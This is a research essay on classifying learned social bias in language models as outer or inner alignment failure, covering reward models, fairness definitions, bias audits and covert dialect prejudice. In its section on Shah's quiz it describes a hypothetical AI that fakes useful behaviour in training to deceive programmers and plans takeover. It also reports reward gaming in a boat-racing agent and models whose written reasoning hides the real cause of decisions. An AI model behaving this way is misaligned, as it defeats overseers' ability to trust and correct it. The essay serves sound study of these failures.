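Suppose labellers are even-handed about engineers, but few of their comparisons involve any. A developer builds a reward model from a language model that associates engineers with men, and the reward model ends up scoring "he" slightly higher than "she" for engineers. This is an inner failure relative to the preference data, because the labels were correct and never rewarded the bias. There were too few relevant comparisons to rule it out, so the association carried over from the language model. Pretraining acts here as an inductive bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains more generally that many different reward models can fit the same feedback, so one can generalise badly even from correct labels.

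The developer then trains an assistant on this reward, and the assistant writes "he" nearly every time. The assistant has learned what its objective rewards. Because the reward scores this behaviour highly, the failure is an outer one by Ngo's rule. The failure is also outer if the reward favours neither pronoun and the 9 to 1 odds remain only because of the penalty, since the penalty is part of the objective.

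| Stage | What training optimises | Source of the stereotype | Failure at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of human text | The text | Outer, or none if developers wanted a model of the text |
| Reward modelling | Agreement with labellers | The starting model | Inner |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward minus penalty | The reward model, the penalty or both | Outer |

The experiments by Christian and colleagues support the second row only in part. Two reward models trained on the same data had different values, so the data alone did not determine those values. The experiments do not show which model, if either, has the wrong values. To establish that a societal bias is an inner alignment failure, researchers would have to show that even-handed labels produced a reward model that treats groups unequally.

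A single label for the finished assistant therefore doesn't specify which stage it refers to. The stages differ in practice, because more comparisons about engineers could correct the reward model, whereas more reinforcement learning on the slanted reward would only bring the assistant closer to that reward's optimum. Treating the whole pipeline as one training process whose objective is to satisfy the labellers would remove the ambiguity, since the slanted reward would then be an inner failure throughout, but it would hide this difference.

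## Objections to sorting bias into outer and inner failures

Naming the training stage makes the two labels more precise, but they still rest on the same assumptions. Calling a failure outer requires an intended target to compare with the training objective, and calling it inner requires knowing what objective the model has learned. Critics doubt that both are always available in cases of learned bias, and some would stop sorting failures this way altogether.

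### Disagreement about the target

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares training a language model to writing a contract. The developer wants something done, the model does it, and the reward function sets the terms. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every possible prompt and answer. Legal scholars have long held that people cannot write complete contracts because they cannot foresee every situation, and the paper argues that developers cannot write them for models either. One of its examples is a contract that stipulates "no harmful bias", which is incomplete because what counts as harmful, and as bias, depends on the context.

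The developers in the engineer example want an assistant that assumes neither gender. Suppose a user asks for a story set in a British engineering firm in 1950, where nearly all the engineers would have been men. The developers' instruction doesn't settle whether the story should match history, and they may never have considered it. If the assistant makes every engineer a man, the outer test can't be applied, because there is no intended target for this case.

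Developers could fill such gaps one by one if people agreed on how, but Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that they do. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, one of which was justice and fairness. But people who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it covers only processes, such as keeping harmful bias out of a system, or also outcomes, such as who gains and loses from the technology. Gabriel adds that more data on human behaviour cannot settle such questions, since people's choices and beliefs may be wrong.

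Some versions of fairness are also mathematically incompatible. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Johnson cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues about risk scores, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One might want a score to be calibrated, so that in each group, 20% of the people who receive a score of 20% reoffend. One might also want people who will not reoffend to receive the same average score in every group, and likewise for people who will. If the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can meet all three conditions. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows the conflict.

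| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 32 |
| People who receive a score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| People who receive a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Average score of those who do not reoffend | 32% | 24% |
| Average score of those who do | 68% | 50% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, so developers who wanted calibration got what they intended. But if they wanted harmless people to be treated alike, the same score, from the same data, is an outer failure.

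American authorities have recently put conflicting pressures on companies over bias in AI. Colorado had banned "algorithmic discrimination", but it repealed and replaced that law in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on state AI laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with such laws. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) notes that the proposal specifically mentions the Colorado ban. Civil rights advocates fear that federal policy will weaken states' power to regulate discriminatory AI, according to Brown's *Civil Rights Groups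 Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (2026). If a company adjusts a hiring model to recommend women more often, it has corrected a bias on one view, but on the other it may have distorted a truthful output.

Disagreement of this kind is a smaller problem for the outer test than it seems, because the test depends only on what the designers intended, which they can state even if others object to it. The more serious problem is that designers often had no particular intention, and deciding on one after a complaint doesn't help. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that if nobody fixes the intention independently of the outcome, people can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended". He therefore wants alignment judged against a target set in advance.

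One of his examples of a contested target is a 2016 method for removing gender bias from word vectors. It removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so its designers had to judge which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. People can dispute that judgement and still test the vectors against it.

### Whether a stereotype is a belief or a goal

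Even with a settled target, the inner test applies only to a model that pursues something. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo makes this requirement explicit in an alternative to his behavioural rule, where he defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the model's estimate of their value. For example, researchers found neurons in a game-playing model that respond when a teammate is holding the flag, and Ngo thinks it would be strange if these had no bearing on the model's estimate of how good its position is. Under this definition, a model is misaligned if the goals it pursues for their own sake match human preferences poorly, and a model with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Ngo leaves open whether GPT-3 estimates the value of different conversations. If a text predictor doesn't do this, the distinction between outer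 and inner failures doesn't apply to its stereotypes.

Johnson shows that even a very simple system can be biased. Her example is a program that predicts from people's ages whether they are good with computers. It stores a set of labelled examples and gives each new person the most common label among the five people closest in age. If most of the older people in the examples are labelled "bad with computers", a new older person will get that label too. The pattern comes from how the examples are distributed, not from a line of code stating that old people are bad with computers, and Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit".

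This program only stores examples and adjusts nothing, so it has no training objective in the usual sense. There is no loss to compare with the designers' intentions and no goal to compare with the loss, but older people still get worse predictions. An analyst could treat accuracy on new people as an implied objective, and then call the case an outer failure if the labels were prejudiced or accurate learning if they were correct, but either verdict would depend on an objective the analyst had supplied.

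Johnson compares these biases to the assumptions that any learner needs when its evidence doesn't settle a question. A robot that receives flat images has to assume something, such as that light comes from above, to work out the shapes around it. The assumption is useful wherever it is usually true. In a society shaped by discrimination, the assumptions that predict well will include stereotypes. Johnson leaves open whether computers have beliefs in the full sense, but a learned stereotype is closer to a belief than to a goal, because a system could use it in pursuit of almost any goal.

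Suppose two automated recruiters reject the same well-qualified woman. One selects for productivity but underestimates hers, and the other selects for men. If the employer adds her excellent sales record to the file, the first recruiter raises its estimate and accepts her, while the second still rejects her. The first recruiter has the goal its developers intended, and its mistake is factual. Calling both cases inner failures obscures the fact that better information would correct only one of them.

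Shah and colleagues use a behavioural definition of goals for goal misgeneralisation. This avoids the objection, but it cannot separate a mistaken belief from an unwanted goal without a test like the one with the sales record. Ngo mainly uses the definition based on internal goals because he thinks the behavioural one overemphasises failures in existing systems relative to those in more goal-directed future systems. That emphasis is a reason to prefer the behavioural definition when studying stereotypes in existing systems.

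### Harms spread over many decisions

Some unfairness is visible only across many outputs. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of medical questions correctly when people write in standard English, and 90% when they write in a dialect. Each wrong answer is the kind of mistake that people writing in standard English also encounter. The unfairness is the difference between the two rates. Mire and colleagues measured a similar gap for African American Language in reward models.

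Ngo's behavioural rule treats incompetent behaviour as a failure of capability, not as outer or inner misalignment. Taken literally, the rule means that worse service for dialect speakers is not an alignment failure. But a model's capabilities depend partly on what training rewarded. If only 2% of the training text is in the dialect, a model of limited size can handle the dialect badly with little effect on its average loss. The developers chose to minimise that average, so the failure may be an outer one, as with the strongly regularised networks that neglected blond men.

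Small differences also add up. Suppose many employers use a screening tool that passes 50% of men and 49% of equally qualified women. If ten million women apply, 100,000 fewer of them pass than would at the men's rate. Großmann makes the related point that rare failures become numerous when people use a system millions of times. A skew is harder to deal with than a rare failure because nobody can identify the 100,000 wrong decisions, most of which concern borderline candidates who could reasonably have passed or failed.

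This is a problem for any rule that checks the training feedback item by item. It is less of a problem for the outer test, because developers can set an objective for a whole set of decisions. Equal opportunity, the constraint Blum and Stangl studied, is one such objective, and a developer can check the tool's pass rates against it.

A bias that develops after deployment is harder to classify. Großmann describes work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, in which a system sends police to places with high recorded crime and then learns from what they record. Ensign and colleagues found that small differences between places can keep growing even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

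In a simplified case, two districts, North and South, have the same crime rate, but past records show 11 crimes in North and 10 in South. Each day, the system sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime. Crimes are recorded only where the patrol is, so North's total keeps rising, South's stays at 10, and the patrol never moves.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats predictive policing as a case of a misspecified objective. The police supposedly want less crime, but the system learns from arrests, which are a poor measure of it, so this is an outer failure. But the bias in the simplified case was hardly present in the original data, and balancing the data would not have prevented it. If both districts had started with 10 recorded crimes, the first patrol would have started the same loop.

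### Shah's quiz

Rohin Shah, who was lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, argues that researchers should not try to sort every failure into outer or inner. In his 2023 post *Pop quiz*, he reports asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two descriptions of an imaginary disaster.

In the shorter description, developers train an AI system to propose changes to a program's code, called pull requests. Human programmers reward the system for each useful change, and during training they always judge correctly. After deployment, the system forces people to spend all day approving useless changes. The longer description adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code only to deceive the programmers while planning to take over the world.

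A majority called the shorter description an outer failure, and almost everyone called the longer one an inner failure. But the longer description just adds detail to the shorter one, so anyone who thinks the longer one is clearly inner should call the shorter one either inner or ambiguous.

Shah suspects that the wording drove the answers. People may say "outer" when a description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on how the trained model works. The quiz was small and informal, and Shah notes that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence of first impressions than of considered views. One commenter also defended answering "outer" for the shorter description, arguing that an outer failure was the more likely cause given so little information.

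One can describe a biased model in a way that suggests an outer failure or an inner one, and both descriptions could be true of the same model. "Developers trained an assistant on text in which most engineers are men, and it calls a user's engineer 'he'" sounds like an outer failure. "The assistant has an internal association between engineering and men, which it applies to a user's engineer" sounds like an inner one.

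*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests that intuitions also conflict because the terms originally described general AI systems whose reward was supposed to cover all human values. With a narrow system, people feel that the reward should only have to cover the task. For example, Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system that translates "o bir mühendis" into English has to add a gender or find a way to avoid it. If avoiding stereotypes is part of translating well, a reward that ignores them is wrong. If the reward only has to measure whether the English is a possible translation, then it is right to reward "he is an engineer", and any fault is in the training process.

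Shah would keep the distinction only to organise a plan. Developers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the model would behave badly, so they can correct those too. Building the feedback process roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and searching for new situations to inner alignment. For pronouns, the developers would decide whether labellers should reward "they", train the labellers to do so, and then look for prompts on which the assistant still assumes a gender. They could do this without agreeing on what kind of failure the original stereotype was. Even here, Shah would rather drop the two terms and talk about things like feedback quality and data distribution.

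Alex Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* by objecting to the plan itself. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Suppose a developer wants a model to give "he" and "she" equal probability, but the model keeps picking up a male association from related words. The developer might train it on sentences that use "she" 60% of the time and end up with an even split. The training objective doesn't match what the developer wants, and the model doesn't match the training objective, but the model behaves as the developer intended. Most of Turner's argument has little bearing on stereotypes, because his main concern is powerful agents that might exploit flaws in any objective. The chisel comparison still applies, because a mismatch with the objective is not a fault in itself.

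Shah's plan is more useful for building a new model than for explaining an existing one. A developer who discovers a bias still has to decide whether to change the feedback or the range of training situations, and Shah credits the feedback rule with distinguishing these two repairs. He also accepts that some cases are clear, such as an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly because the game's score rewarded it. But he objects that most real cases are mixtures. Suppose labellers wrongly prefer "he" in three comparisons out of a hundred, and the model generalises from them too broadly. The rule does not specify whether that is enough bad feedback to make the failure outer.

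### Ways to keep the distinction

Ngo's rule based on causes can handle mixtures of outer and inner failure if people ask how much of a bias would disappear after a given change to the training signal. For the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, at least 84% of the gap in illness between Black and White patients with equal scores depended on the label.

The shares of a bias attributed to outer and inner failures do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 90% only because its corpus links workshops with men and its learning method extends that link to engineers. Removing either the link or the extension would lower the probability to 50%, so each cause is responsible for all 40 points. A developer can still report the effect of each change, but there is no single correct way to divide the bias between outer and inner failures.

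Whether a failure counts as outer or inner can also change as methods improve. Ngo notes that if developers learn to reward a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, they could prevent more failures by changing the reward, so more failures would count as outer. He regards this as an advantage because turning an obscure inner failure into a legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

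Another option is to specify a stage and a target with every label. The 90% model, for instance, would be an outer failure of pretraining relative to the target of assuming no gender. LaCroix defends a general version of this idea, in which alignment is always relative to particular people and a matter of degree. He places misalignment on three axes. The objectives axis roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and the information axis, which concerns what people can observe and verify about a system, roughly corresponds to inner alignment. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, including those of people who are affected by a system but have no control over it. A hiring model can therefore be aligned with the employer but misaligned with the applicants.

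The principals axis covers a dispute that the terms "outer" and "inner" leave out. The information axis matches inner alignment less closely, because a network that relies on a shortcut does so whether or not anyone can observe it. LaCroix places biased arrest data on the objectives axis in one passage and traces the same problem to the information axis in another. He says that the axes can be separated in analysis but interact in practice, so they do not sort cases into exclusive categories.

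A company that states its target can also choose one that its product already meets. Großmann's requirement to fix the target in advance only prevents the company from changing it after a complaint. Gabriel argues that because reasonable people hold different values, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles rather than to identify the true morality and impose it. Stanczak and colleagues want the communities a model affects to help decide what it should optimise. Großmann finds this approach more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process.

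Another proposal is to treat data as a third category, alongside the objective and what the model learned. Kenton and colleagues already list data separately in their account of misspecification. The category is practical because developers often change a dataset without changing the loss function or the learning method. But it groups faults that need different repairs, such as those in Suresh and Guttag's smile detector and hiring model.

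Johnson's computer-skills program illustrates this, because the same stored examples, and so the same predictions, could arise in three ways. The examples might come from a library on a day when teenagers were teaching social media to residents of a care home, so that the sample exaggerates the difference between young and old. The person who labelled the examples might have been prejudiced against older people. Or the examples might be a fair sample with correct labels, in a society where older people have had fewer chances to learn. In that last case, the data contain no error to correct.

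## Detecting bias under each classification

Each classification predicts where a bias should appear, so researchers can test some of them by observing a model without changing it.

| Classification | Where the bias should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified objective | In the labels or reward scores, and in the model's behaviour on familiar inputs | Even-handed labels and rewards |
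| Accurate learning | In group rates that match the corpus in comparable contexts | Rates well above or below those in the corpus |
| Goal misgeneralisation | In cases where a shortcut and the intended feature point to different answers | An equally large bias in the labels |
| Contested target | In auditors' verdicts, which differ even when the auditors accept the same results | Agreement on a target set in advance |

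For a text predictor, the first two rows can predict the same observation. The 90% model matches its corpus whether its developers wanted a record of human writing or an even-handed assistant, and no test of the model reveals which they wanted. Checking whether the bias grows as prediction improves does not settle this either, because better prediction brings the model closer to a faithful copy of the corpus in both cases.

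Goal misgeneralisation is easier to recognise if the labels are available. The hair-colour networks with weak regularisation, for example, classified nearly all the training photographs of blond men correctly but misclassified most new ones. Companies seldom publish the preference data used to train their assistants, so outside researchers can often examine only the assistants' behaviour.

### Matched-pair audits

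The standard way to look for unequal treatment is a matched-pair audit. An auditor makes two versions of an application that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Economists used the same idea when they sent employers résumés with different names. Models are easier to audit than employers because an auditor can submit both versions to the same model without the first affecting the second.

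Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications to a model, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Woman's version approved | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version approved | 600 | 45 |
| Man's version rejected | 15 | 340 |

The model approves 64.5% of the men's versions and 61.5% of the women's. In 940 of the 1,000 pairs, the name made no difference. If the name had no effect overall, the other 60 pairs should split about evenly, but the model approved only the man's version in 45 and only the woman's in 15. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired decisions, gives (45 − 15)²/(45 + 15) = 15, and chance would produce a result at least that large about once in 10,000 audits. If the auditor had compared 1,000 men with 1,000 unrelated women, the same three-point gap could easily have been due to chance, because the applicants' finances would also have differed.

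The audit shows that names affect the model's decisions, but not why. At least three histories could produce this table:

- The model learned from loan officers who favoured men with the same finances. The labels were biased, so this is an outer failure.
- The model learned to predict repayment, and women with the same recorded finances had repaid slightly less often because they later earned less. This is accurate learning from an unequal society.
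- The loan officers were fair, but most women in the records had short credit histories, and the model learned to treat a woman's name as a sign of risk. This is closest to goal misgeneralisation.

The auditor needs the training records to tell these apart. In the third case, the model's decisions should match the loan officers' on most ordinary applications and be wrong mainly on unusual ones, such as those from women with long credit histories. The auditor can't see this from the matched pairs alone, because swapping the names creates many of those unusual combinations.

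### Biases that models do not mention

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reasoning many models now write before they answer often leaves out the cause of their decision. The paper automates the matched-pair audit with a program in which a language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect decisions, such as religion or a formal writing style. The program then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. It reports a bias if the attribute shifts decisions significantly and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

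The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

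Across the three tasks, all 22 unmentioned gender effects in six of the models favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Many of these effects come from different tests of the same bias, such as changing a pronoun or a first name. The effects ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found biases in the same directions in the hiring data.

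The seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cited one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Race can still affect a decision when the model mentions it, so a search for unmentioned biases can make a model that mentions race look fairer than it is.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method caught 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It is less reliable at identifying what caused a change, because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended attribute. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for such reasons. The hiring task covered only one software engineering job, so the preference for women may not extend to other occupations.

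Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave users to judge whether it is unfair. Suppose a model admits minority applicants at a rate five percentage points higher than other applicants with identical records. An auditor who wants identical records treated identically would object, while one who wants admissions to offset unequal schooling might not. The auditors could agree on every figure, so further testing of the model would not resolve their disagreement. Grok's reasoning differed in a similar way between tasks, treating an applicant's background as a point in favour of university admission but as irrelevant to a loan.

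### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A model has covert bias if it shows bias when a group is only hinted at but none when the group is named. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for covert bias in 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. One tweet ends "cus they be feelin too real", and its counterpart ends "because they feel too real". They inserted each tweet into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

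The models linked African American English with adjectives such as "ignorant" and "lazy", and these associations most closely matched the stereotypes that American students had reported in 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

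Hofmann and colleagues found that the most recent models they tested produced only positive stereotypes when the prompts named African Americans. They also compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They scored each model's five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| How the prompt identified the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
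| By name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| By dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice than smaller ones.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in more than human feedback. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by running its own preference training on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It used several preference datasets and, on Llama, three training methods. The models' covert associations kept the same general pattern, while their overt ones changed more. Llama 3 linked African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones, so the covert pattern was not simply negative.

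Some newer models also treat people differently when a question is indirect. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on quotations from authors matched for fame by number of Google results. The models named white authors, and especially white men, more often. GPT-5.1 correctly identified the novelist Alice Walker when asked who had written a quotation, but left her out when asked to summarise its context. The models still favoured white authors when the prompt supplied the author's name, so differences in what the models knew cannot explain the whole gap.

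### Associations in models that pass direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with a model that seemed to have little bias. On a standard test of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it and seven other models a task based on the Implicit Association Test. The model gets a list of words and writes one of two group labels or names after each. The bias score is

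(share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit it) − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Because they must label every word, a high score shows that a model's labels are consistent, not that the underlying association is strong.

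Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 invented profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended which should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. It tended to choose the white candidate for the executive post. Its decisions were less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word task for 15 of the stereotypes on newer models, with and without written reasoning.

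| Model family | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

For Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they had to compare GPT-4.1 with o3, which may differ in other ways. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values learned in post-training, which cover stereotypes but not ordinary word associations. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports a similar effect from a prompt to reconsider, after which ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word associations.

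### Whether covert bias is an inner failure

A model that treats people fairly only when their group is named looks like a case of goal misgeneralisation. If labellers rewarded fair answers about named groups, a model could earn that reward either by treating everyone equally or by avoiding unflattering statements about any group named in the prompt. A model that learned the second rule would pass tests that name the group but fail a test that indicates it only through dialect.

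Hofmann and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Under the penalised-reward formula, when two responses earn equal reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model. An objective that covers only statements about named groups would therefore make overt stereotypes more favourable and leave covert ones roughly unchanged, which is close to what Hofmann and Barnhart found. On this account, the failure is outer, because post-training rewarded the wrong surface behaviour. The reward may even reinforce the prejudice, since some of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested gave lower scores to African American Language.

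A covert bias that grows during post-training is harder to explain. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. They asked each version either to rate statements linking "black" with negative things, such as guilt and weapons, or to match "black" and "white" with positive and negative words.

| Test | Base model | Post-trained model | Unbiased result |
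|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The researchers always took each model's most likely answer, so a modest change in probabilities could have changed many answers. Even so, a reward that did not depend on the choice would not by itself explain the rise.

Sun and colleagues think the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" as colours in this task, and so does not apply what it learned about race. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the result was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. Representations inside a smaller Llama model also looked more like colour than race, and strengthening the representation of race reduced the bias.

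This may be an inner failure, because the model learned a rule about race and did not apply it where the wording was ambiguous. But if the model reads the words as colours, the test may partly measure old associations between darkness and evil, which differ from prejudice against Black people. The same problem affects the results of Bai and colleagues, who found the strongest racial associations with words such as "black" and "dark" and weaker ones with African names.

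The findings on reasoning show that some models can give less biased answers, which helps to meet one condition for goal misgeneralisation. They don't show that the feedback was correct. To test that, researchers could take pairs of answers about dialect speakers, one fair and one prejudiced, and score them with the reward model used in training. If the fair answers score clearly higher and the assistant still gives prejudiced ones, the reward didn't cause the failure, although the drift penalty might have. If the scores are about equal or the prejudiced answers score higher, the assistant's failure is outer, even if the reward model itself misgeneralised from fair labels.

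### When measures of bias disagree

All these comparisons depend on the tests measuring the bias that matters. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined this assumption for word vectors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Researchers had often measured bias with the association test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced, and assumed that lowering the score would make applications fairer.

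Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made word vectors more or less biased by removing some training sentences or adjusting the finished vectors. They then used the vectors in two kinds of application. One worked out whom a pronoun refers to, for instance whether "she" can be a farmer, and the other detected hate speech, in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the association score and the gap in the application's performance between groups were moderately correlated in a few conditions, but uncorrelated or negatively correlated in most.

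Later work found that the relationship depends on what researchers compare. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a 2021 survey, fine-tuned five more modern language models on a dataset of biographies and found that some internal measures tracked bias there closely, and others less so. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong correlation, but measured internal bias on a different dataset from the application's, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

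*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment, using words from each application's test to measure bias in the vectors. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Mismatched word lists therefore explain part of the original result. But even with an association score of zero, the pronoun system performed differently on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

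Evidence from language models is also mixed. Bai and colleagues found that each one-point rise in GPT-4's word-association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt, so its word associations may have influenced the decision that followed.

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, on each task separately. The study used Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. When the models divided 100 points among possible schools or universities for a surname, seven of the eight gave high-status institutions significantly more points if the surname was elite than if it was common. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini. Rare surnames without elite associations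 did not produce the same effect, so unfamiliarity does not explain it.

The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three models were less certain but showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Across the eight models, the strength of the association barely predicted its effect on decisions (r = 0.20). With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a real relationship could have gone undetected.

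The two studies also tested different kinds of decision. Abdullah X's models scored each candidate separately on stated evidence, whereas Bai and colleagues' models divided tasks between two people distinguished by little besides their names. A model may ignore a surname when it has grades to compare and rely on it when it has nothing else, so auditing one kind of decision may not reveal how the model makes the other.

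## Changing the training data or training stage to locate a bias

Observing a finished model can rule out some explanations of a bias, but different training histories can produce the same behaviour. Researchers can distinguish between the remaining explanations by changing one input to training, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the bias changes. Christian and colleagues did this by training reward models from two different language models on the same preference data.

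In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo similarly suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent a failure. The smaller and easier the change, the more clearly the failure is outer. Ngo thinks researchers might measure this with techniques that trace a model's outputs to individual training examples.

Training is also partly random. Two runs on the same data can start from different random numbers and process the data in a different order, so they produce slightly different models. Researchers can attribute a shift in bias to a change in the data only if the shift is larger than the usual difference between repeated runs.

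### Removing individual documents

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) applied this logic to single documents. They trained GloVe word vectors on 20 years of New York Times articles and measured bias with the association test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced. Science words were closer than arts words to male terms, with an effect size of 1.14.

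Retraining without each article in turn would have taken far too long, so they estimated the result. If w is a word's vector, its value after removing an article is approximately

w − H⁻¹(g′ − g),

where g and g′ are the slopes of the loss at w with and without the article, and H is the curvature of the loss. Removing an article tilts the loss slightly, and the formula estimates how far the vector would slide before it settled again. To check the estimates, the researchers removed whole sets of articles and retrained with several random seeds. The predicted and actual changes matched closely (r² of at least 0.985), although the formula understated changes large enough to reverse the bias.

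Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the score. Across two corpora and two associations, 38 of 40 chosen sets changed the score significantly when removed, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

This looks like an outer failure by Ngo's measure, because a few examples had a big effect. But it is unclear what it would mean to correct those examples. The articles that raised the score most were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers, and included obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences. If those reports were true, the vectors accurately reflected a profession with few women, and deleting the articles would lower the score by removing evidence of that imbalance.

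The test also makes the bias seem to depend on fewer articles than it does. It averages over short lists of words, and a handful of articles can greatly shift the vector of a rare word such as "astronomy" or "hers". Brunet and colleagues found that the vectors of rarer test words shifted more.

Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. A developer who searched the corpus for the test words would have missed these articles.

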